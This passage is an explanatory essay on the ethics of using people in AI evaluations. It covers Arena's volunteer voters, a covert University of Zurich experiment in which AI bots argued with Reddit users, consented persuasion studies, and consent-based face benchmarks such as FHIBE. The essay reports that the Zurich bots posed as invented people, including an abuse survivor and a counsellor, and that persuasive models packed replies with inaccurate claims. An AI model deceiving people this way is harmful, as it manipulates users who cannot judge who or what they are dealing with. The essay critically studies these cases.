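In the DIVE study of harmful images, by contrast, ethnicity mattered more than age. The two results are compatible, because liking a chatbot's reply is a different judgment from finding an image harmful, so a team cannot assume that the same attribute will matter most from one test to the next.

Participants often saw no difference between the models on safety, declaring a tie in 65% of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" but in only 10% on the overall winner. Most had asked for information, which seldom leads a model to produce unsafe responses. Petrova and colleagues conclude that testing safety requires specially designed scenarios. This seems right, since asking people which model they prefer is a poor test of safety even when the sample is excellent.

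All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of participants the paper recommends. One, Andrew Gordon, also advised the PRISM team. In a company update, Sinha (2025) wrote that demand for human data was rising and that leading AI developers needed Prolific's experts to evaluate their models. Prolific's commercial interest is a reason to check the findings rather than dismiss them, and the company has published the data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) already uses a larger version of the dataset, with 174,000 votes on 33 models. In the subset it analyses, votes per ethnic group range from 1,392 to 14,266, so the quotas did not produce equal numbers of votes across ethnic groups.

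HUMAINE's documentation is less detailed than PRISM's. The paper describes no consent form or ethics review. It reports pay of £9 an hour, which Petrova and colleagues call the platform's recommended rate and consider ethical. But several of the models tested date from 2025, when the UK minimum wage for people aged 21 and over rose to £12.21.

Prolific has since widened the pool beyond the US and UK. Its *HUMAINE* page mentions Asia-Pacific, the Middle East, North Africa and "China expat communities". The last group illustrates a sampling frame problem, because Chinese people abroad may have quite different views from people in China.

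### Arena's unpaid voters

Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, lets anyone take part through its website instead of recruiting a sample. Visitors type a request, receive replies from two unnamed models, vote for the better one and then learn which models they were. The votes determine a public ranking. Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and says it now attracts tens of millions of visitors a month, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese news site IT之家.

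Arena publishes little about who votes. Its *FAQ* mentions AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", but gives no numbers. People choose whether and how often to vote, so a keen programmer may vote hundreds of times while most people never vote. Extra votes make the ranking more precise, but only as a measure of what these volunteers prefer. Without a breakdown by age or country, outsiders cannot weight the votes to correct for this.

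When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Arena's data, OpenAI's GPT models did much better than in PRISM, and Zephyr did worse. Differences in who took part may explain some of this gap, but Arena's users also brought more coding and practical tasks, while PRISM steered people towards values and controversial topics. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

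Volunteers accept Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) just by browsing the site. They give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use what they type and earn money from it. Companies whose models supply the replies may also use the conversations to improve their products. The terms forbid anyone to pay or accept payment for votes. Otherwise, a developer could buy a higher rank. In return, volunteers get free use of leading models.

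The work has become valuable. Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

Conversations reach the public and AI developers. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, planned to release 20% of the votes along with the prompts and answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes an undated release of 140,000 conversations. Developers can also test unreleased models under code names. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), they receive conversation data from those tests after Arena uses software to remove personal and sensitive details.

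Arena discloses this sharing in its FAQ, so it is more open than Facebook was about its news feed experiment. An older *Chatbot Arena Policy* from LMArena allowed the public release of prompts only from users who had consented, though this may have meant only that they had accepted the terms. The licence is irrevocable, with no equivalent of PRISM's 14-day withdrawal period, although European volunteers may still be able to demand erasure under the GDPR if Arena can trace the data to them.

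Arena now also ranks models on alignment. IT之家 reports that the ranking covers whether a model takes actions the user did not request, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. If the ranking relies on volunteers to notice these failures, it matters a great deal who they are. Programmers, for example, would probably notice a false claim that their code had been fixed but might miss one about a pension form.

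## Persuasion tests on unwitting Reddit users

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with Reddit users and try to change their minds. Unlike Arena's voters, these users did not know that AI was involved.

The team worked on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with about 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, they award it a "delta" (∆), so the forum keeps a public record of which arguments worked.

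### The bots and their invented identities

The researchers have stayed anonymous, but they explained their method in a summary of the results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of AI reply:

- Generic replies came from models that saw only the post.
- Personalised replies drew on a profile of the poster. Another model read up to 100 of her latest posts and comments and guessed her gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
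- Community-aligned replies came from a model that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

For each post, the software produced 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

In some comments, the bots posed as invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several of these comments. In a thread about sexual violence against men, one bot described being the victim of statutory rape at 15. Another argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers did not mention these personas in their summary, although they said one of them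 had read and approved each comment.

The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team started with 34 accounts, but 21 were soon shadow-banned, so other users could no longer see their posts. The other 13 remained in use.

### How persuasive the bots were

The researchers measured persuasion as the share of replies that won a delta:

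| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The gap between the bots and the human commenters is large, but the comparison is rough. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded posts that were later deleted. If people who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the rates for the bots are too high. The rate for personalised replies would still be about 8%, well above the human figure, if deletions were spread evenly across the three types and none of the deleted posts had produced a delta.

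The comparison was also uneven because the human comments included whatever people wrote quickly in threads they chose themselves, while each bot comment was the best of 16. Users can award a delta publicly without giving anything up, so it doesn't show whether they still held the new view a week later.

The profiles made little difference. Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, which could easily be chance.

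The researchers also reported that no user had raised concerns about AI-written comments, and suggested that networks of bots could blend into online communities. Users may well have noticed nothing, but a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

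### The ethics committee and the reaction

The project went to an ethics committee at the University of Zurich in April 2024 as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers nonetheless broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI content and told participants nothing until the experiment was over.

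The researchers wrote that the committee had approved the study. The university replied that its committee's recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. A US ethics board could have blocked the study. According to The Decoder, the moderators also complained that the team had changed its method without going back to the committee.

The moderators heard about the experiment from the researchers and told the forum in late April 2025. They said they would have refused permission if asked. They also filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication. In the reply they quoted, the university said the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also said it had formally warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment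 using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts and removed their comments. Within days the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. Their summary still circulates because Retraction Watch kept a copy.

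Responsibility for the experiment is still unclear. The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users, but first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university promised an internal inquiry and a stricter review process that would involve online communities before an experiment begins. No outcome of the inquiry appears to be public.

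### The case for going without consent

The researchers defended the study by arguing that the risk was low, that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be, and that asking for consent would have ruined the test. They said consent-based experiments cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors".

This defence fairly closely matches the Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent: the research must pose minimal risk, be impracticable without the waiver and, where appropriate, be explained to participants afterwards. The rule is only a point of comparison here, because the project was Swiss. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gave a similar list in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She added that the knowledge must be worth the intrusion, that people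 must be able to withdraw their data afterwards, and that the community's representatives must agree.

Hurst counts a study as low-risk if it exposes people only to the risks of daily life. The researchers could reasonably argue that most of their comments met this standard. People on the forum ask to be contradicted, strangers on Reddit lie all the time, and the bots wrote only about 10 to 15 of the roughly 7,000 posts the forum receives each day. But the bots' share of posts is a poor measure of the risk to someone who tells a supposed fellow survivor about her own abuse. Hurst thought that the bot posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study as low-risk, although she conceded that she might not have foreseen it as a committee member.

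The profiling is also hard to call minimal. Each comment in a user's history was public, but most users would not expect a stranger to read a hundred of them to work out their ethnicity and politics. The Common Rule would require the profiling to be indispensable, and it was not, since two of the three types of reply needed no profile.

Such tests also pose a risk to the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. A committee that considers only the individual participant could easily miss this risk.

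**Impracticability.** The researchers needed participants who did not know which comments came from AI, so they had a reason not to label the comments. But they could still have asked the moderators, who could have kept the secret. They probably didn't ask because the moderators would have refused. A refusal would have made the study impossible in that forum, but if it also counted as a reason to skip consent, no community could turn researchers away.

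**Debriefing.** The team disclosed the experiment as planned, by writing to the moderators, who then told everyone at once. Hurst's version of a debrief requires more, including letting each person keep her data out of the analysis. The decision to abandon the dataset had much the same effect, but it came only after the outcry.

The social value of the research is the strongest part of the defence. Even Logan MacGregor, a moderator who said he felt violated, thought the researchers were right about the dangers of AI and probably meant well. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the experiment but defend the practice of experimenting online. But a study's value depends on its quality, and because the bots invented personal histories, the data can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of sympathy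 for a bot posing as a rape survivor. That matters less if the aim was to imitate a dishonest campaign, but then the stated design should have included the false identities.

### OpenAI's test on old posts

OpenAI had already used the same forum to test persuasion without deceiving anybody, and described the test in the system card, or safety report, for its o1 model (OpenAI, 2024). The company collected existing posts from r/ChangeMyView and persuasive replies that people had written to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters saw a post with one reply, written by either a person or a model, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

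From 3,000 such scores, OpenAI calculated a percentile for each model, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model scores higher than a randomly chosen human reply. Taking its persuasion tests together, OpenAI concluded that o1 wrote arguments about as persuasive as human ones but did not outperform the best human writers.

In this test, a rater with no strong view on teachers' pay judges whether an argument ought to convince someone who has one, and nobody actually changes their mind. This method may reward replies that merely sound impressive. The Zurich team's measure was better in this respect because the person who held the opinion decided whether the reply had worked.

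In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to track severe risks (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*), so it no longer needs the persuasion test to classify a model under that framework. It may still run the test for other purposes. To address persuasion risks, OpenAI now relies on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter.

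The original posters had agreed to Reddit's terms, which allow the company to license their posts to others. They had not agreed to take part in a persuasion test, and many wrote their posts before such tests existed. OpenAI also has a deal with Reddit to train models on the site's content. The moderators clearly distinguished the two projects, noting that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy and had not experimented on anyone.

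Most research ethics rules don't require informed consent for studies of public posts, since the posts are already public and nobody interacts with the people who wrote them. Reuse can still upset people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its authors retracted because it had distressed the community it studied. It also cites a 2021 finding that, of the Reddit studies examined, only 13.9% mentioned ethics review.

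### A very large experiment with consent

While the bots were posting on Reddit, a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities was running a far bigger persuasion experiment with people who had agreed to take part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reports three studies with a total of 76,977 participants. The team recruited English-speaking adults in the UK through Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. Ethics bodies at Oxford and MIT and a review board at the institute approved the research.

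Participants passed a short writing test and read a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model. Each received a random political issue, rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view. Most then talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. They had to send at least two messages to earn a fixed fee, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the statements again and received a debrief. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

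The consent form disclosed the AI, but the team's description of the form does not mention persuasion. This is the usual compromise in such research, in which people know they are in a study but learn its full purpose only at the end.

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with the control group, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved it by 15.9. The main findings were these:

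- A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% or 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.
- Special training and different instructions increased persuasion by up to 51% and 27%, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.
- Models persuaded best when they packed their replies with facts, but those facts were less reliable. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.
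- Giving a model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

The last result is directly relevant to the Zurich experiment, where profiling also produced a tiny gain. The Zurich team had too few posts to tell a small effect from none. The British study measured the effect far more precisely, and its participants had supplied the information themselves.

### Whether consent would have spoiled the Zurich test

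The researchers were right that volunteers in a survey may behave differently from people going about their day. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Kalla gave some of his 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

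Part of that difference must reflect how rarely people bring up economic policy with a chatbot. This is Kalla's point, since people outside a survey can talk about something else. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Survey results can therefore be a poor forecast of what happens elsewhere. Kalla's experiment also shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion over weeks with people they have recruited, without sending bots to strangers.

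How well people resist persuasion by an AI depends on what they know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of UK Prolific workers, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when participants knew its purpose was to persuade them. Knowing only that they are talking to an AI seems to protect people much less. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which everyone argued with an AI but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in convincing a machine. The topics were mild, such as the best time of day to exercise. But PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a study of 955 people in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not participants recognised it as an AI.

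Users of r/ChangeMyView already know that people replying to them want to persuade them, because the rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge it. The researchers hid only that AI had written the comments and that an experiment was taking place. Telling users in advance that some replies might come from AI would therefore probably have damaged the test less than the researchers assumed.

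The team could have sought consent by inviting members, with the moderators' permission, to join a study lasting several months. Those who agreed would know that some of the replies they received might come from AI, that nobody would tell them which until the end, and that they could then withdraw their data. The study would run in a closed copy of the forum, so that people who hadn't agreed wouldn't read the bots' comments. The bots would make no claims about their own lives. Human volunteers would answer a random selection of the posts, which would give a much better comparison with the AI replies than the forum's ordinary comments.

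Volunteers might be more suspicious than usual, but they would be equally suspicious of the human replies, so comparing AI and human replies would still be informative. Volunteers would differ from people who decline, and some might refuse on principle to award a delta to anything that read like AI. The design could not show how often unsuspecting strangers are persuaded, the one thing the secret experiment was better placed to measure. It could have tested nearly everything else, including whether AI is more persuasive than people and whether personal profiles make it more so. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approach them first, though they might have turned down this version too.

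### Why persuasion tests use people up

A persuasion test changes the opinions it measures. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Someone a chatbot has persuaded about rent controls, for example, therefore can't be a naive participant in a later test on that topic.

Suppose her agreement starts at 40 out of 100 and chatbot A raises it to 50. A month later, 40% of the gain remains, so she is at 44. Chatbot B then brings her back to 50. A's measured gain is ten points and B's is only six, although both left her at 50. B may be the weaker persuader, or she may have already heard B's best arguments, or she may remember her earlier answers and want to be consistent. Her scores can't show which explanation is right.

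Swapping the order for half the participants balances this carryover between the chatbots, but participants still aren't naive when they reach the second one. It is cleaner to use each person once per issue and compare groups.

A new issue solves only part of the problem, because the debrief has told her that the chatbot was trying to persuade her. If knowing this makes people harder to persuade, the debrief that research ethics requires after one study makes her a less typical participant in the next. In a later experiment, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, so most took part more than once. The team left out a question that could have affected participants' later conversations.

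Using each person only once requires many participants. *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments* (Denison, 2026) describes how Prolific supplied more than 76,000 UK participants for a study of AI persuasion. The client is unnamed, but the numbers of participants, models and conversations match the 2025 study. Prolific's existing pool was too small, so it let in people from its waiting list. It also advertised the study, adjusted the study's description and sent reminders to bring people back for follow-up sessions.

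That is more than twice the number of UK Prolific workers eligible for PRISM in late 2023, although PRISM's conditions were somewhat narrower. The total combines participants from three studies, so it may count some people more than once. People from the waiting list were new to the platform's experiments, which was an advantage, but Prolific had no record of how carefully they worked.

### Article 61 of the EU AI Act

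Article 61 of the EU's AI Act sets a rule on consent for testing high-risk AI systems on the public before they go on the market. It covers tests in real-world conditions, outside the supervised test environments that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and those meant to influence how people vote.

The people on whom the developer tests the system must give their consent freely and in advance. Before they do, the developer has to explain:

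- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause;
- the conditions of the test and how long it will last;
- their right to refuse, or to leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage;
- how they can ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's EU-wide identification number and whom to contact.

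The developer must also date and document the consent and give each person a copy. Law enforcement is exempt if asking for consent would prevent the test.

Article 61 applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. The 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, but the European Commission's proposal for those amendments left Article 61's date unchanged, so it still appears to be correct.

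The article would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment, even if it had been in force. The Act exempts AI systems that exist solely for scientific research, and bots that argue about teachers' pay are not obviously meant to sway an election. The article is more relevant to a company that wants to test a political canvassing bot on voters before selling it. The company would have to say openly what the bot was for, which would make the bot less persuasive. It would also have to ensure that the bot's output could be reversed or disregarded, which is simple enough when the output is a rejected loan application, but nobody knows how to reverse a change of mind.

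## Faces as test data: the FHIBE benchmark

People can supply test data without taking part in the test. To find out whether a face detector works equally well on everyone, a tester runs it on photographs of many people and compares its error rates across groups. The tester needs pictures of real people and has to know which group each person belongs to.

*FairLens* (2026), a test of bias in models that answer questions about images, uses real faces because computer-generated ones can carry distortions and biases from the model that made them. Computer-generated faces would, however, avoid the privacy problem.

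Wrong group labels can make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose a detector misses 10% of older people's faces and 2% of younger people's, and the two groups are equally large. If annotators put one in ten people in each group into the wrong one, the measured rates become 9.2% and 2.8%, and the measured gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.4 even though the detector hasn't changed.

### Scraped photographs and mugshots

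Researchers used to build face datasets by photographing volunteers, but systems that did well on those pictures often struggled with other images. In 2007, Labeled Faces in the Wild collected everyday photographs from the web instead, and later datasets followed its example. *About Face* (2021) surveys 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019, which together contain 145 million images of 17.7 million people.

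One of the largest was MegaFace, which University of Washington researchers built in 2015 from Flickr photographs. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, counts about 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people, from the albums of 48,383 users. All the photographs had Creative Commons licences. Although 69% of those licences prohibited commercial use, companies used MegaFace to promote their face recognition products. A Creative Commons licence only covers what others may do with the photographer's work, and doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed to anything.

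Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, released in 2016, held 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. Microsoft took the images from the web without asking the people pictured, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. Even datasets meant to improve fairness used the same method. IBM's Diversity in Faces (2019) consisted of a million Flickr faces with mostly automatic labels, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

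In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used images the government already held to test 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms. The 18.27 million images showed 8.49 million people and came from mugshots, border crossings, and applications for visas and immigration benefits. Agencies had collected them for travel, immigration and law enforcement, so the people in them had not been photographed for software testing.

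*New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that one part of the study, a search of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, found more false matches for African American women, an error that can lead to a false accusation. The value of this result makes the ethics of using the mugshots harder to judge. People with a mugshot on file are easy for the government to reach, and the Belmont commission warned against selecting people for that reason, but they also have the most to gain if someone exposes the fault.

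### Datasets in use after their withdrawal

In 2019, after critical reports about how researchers and companies used face data, Microsoft took down its face dataset MS-Celeb-1M. The creators of DukeMTMC, which contains surveillance footage from eight cameras on Duke University's campus, also withdrew their dataset, and one of them apologised for violating the ethics board's guidelines.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined whether researchers stopped using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. They read 946 papers that cited these two datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from any of the three. In a 20% sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. This scales up to about 270 and 365 uses in the year after the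 withdrawal. They treat their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative.

One reason is that the data had already spread. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two public archives, five derived datasets still contained its images, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it. The original licence prohibited distribution and allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 repositories offered models trained on the dataset under licences that permit commercial use.

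The creators also never clearly told researchers to stop using the dataset. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over", and the licence disappeared along with the website. A student who found a copy in 2020 might not have known anything was wrong with it.

### How Sony AI built FHIBE

FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, is an attempt to collect test images of people with their consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, Nature, 2025) presents 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The terms of use allow testing but not training, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias.

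Sony AI hired data vendors, which recruited crowdworkers to submit pictures of themselves. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the invitation had to give the pay range, explain that the pictures would become public, and warn that strangers might misuse them, for example for deepfakes or fake dating profiles. Sony told vendors not to pay for referrals or guide people through signing up, in case people felt pressured or rushed past the consent form.

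Everyone identifiable in a picture had to sign a consent form. It covered the release of their face, body and biometric data, the purposes of the dataset, and the transfer of data to countries with weaker privacy laws. An outside ethics board approved the project, though the Common Rule probably would not have required this of a company funding its own research.

Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that. This is a generous hourly rate, but submitting an old photograph takes little time. Sony paid vendors an average of $10.75 per image, so participants can't have received more than that per image on average. In return, Sony may keep the picture in a public dataset for up to 20 years.

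Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns because people usually share them more openly than their gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. Trained annotators labeled only visible details, such as the outline of each body part. Sony also collected information on disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but publishes it only in aggregate.

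Bystanders in FHIBE's images had not consented, so Sony used an image generator to paint over them. It did the same for number plates and identity documents, and staff checked each picture by hand. Blurring faces would have been simpler but could have left people identifiable by other features, such as tattoos. About 10% of the images needed editing, and models performed about equally well on the original and edited versions in the four tasks that the team checked.

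Participants had to pass a short English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the four states, but all have laws on biometric data or privacy that could make a public face dataset legally risky, so the exclusion probably protected Sony more than the states' residents.

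### What the tests found

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face or checking whether two pictures show the same person. The models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29 and on those with lighter skin or Asian ancestry, and worst on people aged 50 and over and on those with darker skin or African ancestry. Individual models could differ sharply. One face detector did worst on people with fairly light skin and African ancestry who use "he", while another did best on people with the same skin tone and ancestry who use "she".

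The detailed labels helped explain some of the performance gaps. Face detectors did worse on people who use "he" pronouns, and baldness was a significant cause for one detector. Face-matching models did worse on people who use "she" pronouns, whose hairstyles varied more. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces.

The team also tested two general models, CLIP and BLIP-2. When asked for a person's occupation, BLIP-2 sometimes answered with stereotypes such as "drug dealer" or "prostitute". When asked what crime someone had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to the image models on sale in late 2026.

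Consent from the people in a benchmark also doesn't cover the people in a model's training data. Two of the three face-matching models were trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and the third on VGGFace2, another withdrawn dataset.

### Cost and fraud

Sony bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent about another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to roughly $74 for each published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at some point over two to three years. Sony discarded 5,855 images, a fifth of the total, because of problems with consent or copyright forms.

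Fraud was a bigger surprise. Anyone could submit a stranger's photograph and collect the money, and vendors paid more for people from hard-to-find groups, such as older people. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images of 1,718 supposed participants, nearly as many people as the final dataset contains. It then searched online by hand for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found pictures of 14, and removed those people too.

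If the same 3.5% rate holds among the people who weren't checked, pictures of about 55 more people are online. Some of them may have posted the photographs themselves, but others may be in a consent-based benchmark without knowing it, and so have no reason to ask Sony to remove them. Xiang and colleagues admit that good pay and the option of sending old photographs may have encouraged the fraud.

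### Meta's Casual Conversations

Meta had already built two test sets with paid participants. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, which contains videos of 3,011 actors chatting in five US cities. Participants gave their own age and gender, and eight raters judged each person's skin tone. The team used the videos to test the five winning programs from a deepfake detection contest. All five did poorly at detecting fakes of people with darker skin, and most of the real videos that all five wrongly flagged as fake showed darker-skinned people.

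*The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes the second set, which covers seven countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia. Participants also reported their language and any disability, and were recorded answering a question or reading aloud from Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*. The recordings can therefore test speech recognition, unlike FHIBE's photographs.

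The table compares these sets with *FACET* (2023), a larger Meta benchmark whose annotators judged the attributes of people in existing photographs. The diversity scores come from Xiang and colleagues, and a higher score means the images are less alike.

| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations | Casual Conversations v2 | *FACET* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,981 | 3,011 | 5,567 | about 50,000 |
| Material | 10,318 photographs | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | about 32,000 photographs |
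| Consent | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Age and gender or pronouns | self-reported | self-reported | self-reported | judged by annotators |
| Visual diversity score | 69.6 | 28.7 | 41.9 | 93.5 |

Most of Meta's videos show someone indoors, facing the camera. FHIBE has more varied poses and settings and many more labels, and it documents consent in more detail. Meta's approach has one clear advantage, because a new video of someone answering a set question is much harder to steal from the web than an old photograph.

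### What withdrawal does to a score

Participants in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony gives the right to withdraw to all participants, while the GDPR grants it mainly to people in Europe. Sony aims to deal with each request within 30 days. It then releases a new version of the dataset without that person's images and asks all registered users by email to delete the old one. Participants in the second Casual Conversations dataset can also withdraw at any time, and Meta's download page, *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), gives an address for requests.

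Letting people withdraw is good for participants but makes scores harder to compare. Suppose a subgroup has 50 people with one picture each, and a model fails on five of them, an error rate of 10%. Five people then withdraw, including two on whom the model failed. That leaves three errors in 45, or 6.7%, so the error rate has fallen by a third although the model hasn't changed. If the model had failed on none of the five who left, its error rate would have risen to 11.1%.

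Random withdrawals leave the rate unchanged on average, but they are likely to change it a lot in small groups. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. Since one person can supply up to ten images, a single withdrawal could empty a group. Withdrawals also may not be random. If older people withdrew more often than others, the overall score would tend to improve because the test would lose some of its hardest cases.

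The simplest remedy is to number each release and report the number with every score, so that readers know the 10% and the 6.7% come from different tests. FHIBE has versions, but Sony withdraws the old ones, as it must for participants' withdrawal of consent to take effect, so nobody can properly test a new model on the version used to test an older one.

Sony also promises to replace withdrawn images where it can, matching pronouns, age group and ancestry as closely as possible. Replacements keep the group at 50 people, but the score can still change. If the model made three errors among the 45 people who stayed, its error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 16%, depending on how it does on the five replacements. Good matches are also hardest to find for the rarest groups, where each person affects the score most.

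Rerunning the old models on the new version is the best solution, because every model is then tested on the same people. This works well for models that anyone can download, but a company may have retired an older commercial model. A tester who saved each person's result can instead delete the results of those who left and recalculate, which takes less work. The old model then has three errors in 45, and a new model can be tested on the same 45 people. Testers should publish, or at least keep, each person's results under a code that lets them remove those results on request.

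### Copies that stay behind

When Sony removes a picture from its server, the copies on other people's computers remain. Sony asks users for their name, organisation and email address, prohibits them from passing the images on, and requires them to delete old versions. Hutiri and Hoag write that Sony will not track technical use, so Sony relies on users to comply. The consent form discloses part of this problem, stating that withdrawal cannot undo publications, software or other technology that third parties have already derived from the data.

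Deletion should still work better for FHIBE than for the datasets withdrawn in 2019, because Sony knows who registered and tells them plainly what to delete. But the licence for MS-Celeb-1M also banned distribution, and copies spread anyway. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers use data, concludes that creators can hardly control a dataset after releasing it openly. Participants who submit a picture therefore can't be certain that nobody will have it in ten years.

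### Whether consented sets test less

Critics can fairly object that datasets collected with consent are small and posed, so a model may do well on them and still fail in real-world use. Xiang and colleagues largely concede this. People in FHIBE tend to stand close to the camera, in the middle of the picture, and models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped datasets for many tasks. MIAP, a scraped dataset, has more than twice FHIBE's visual diversity score.

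The objection is right about the variety of scenes but much weaker about the variety of people. Africa supplies 44.7% of FHIBE's images and 1.7% of MIAP's, while high-income countries supply 11.5% of FHIBE's and 87.5% of MIAP's. A scraped dataset can show people in thousands of unusual positions and still include very few from Nairobi or Manila. FHIBE, in turn, has few images from Europe (4.4%).

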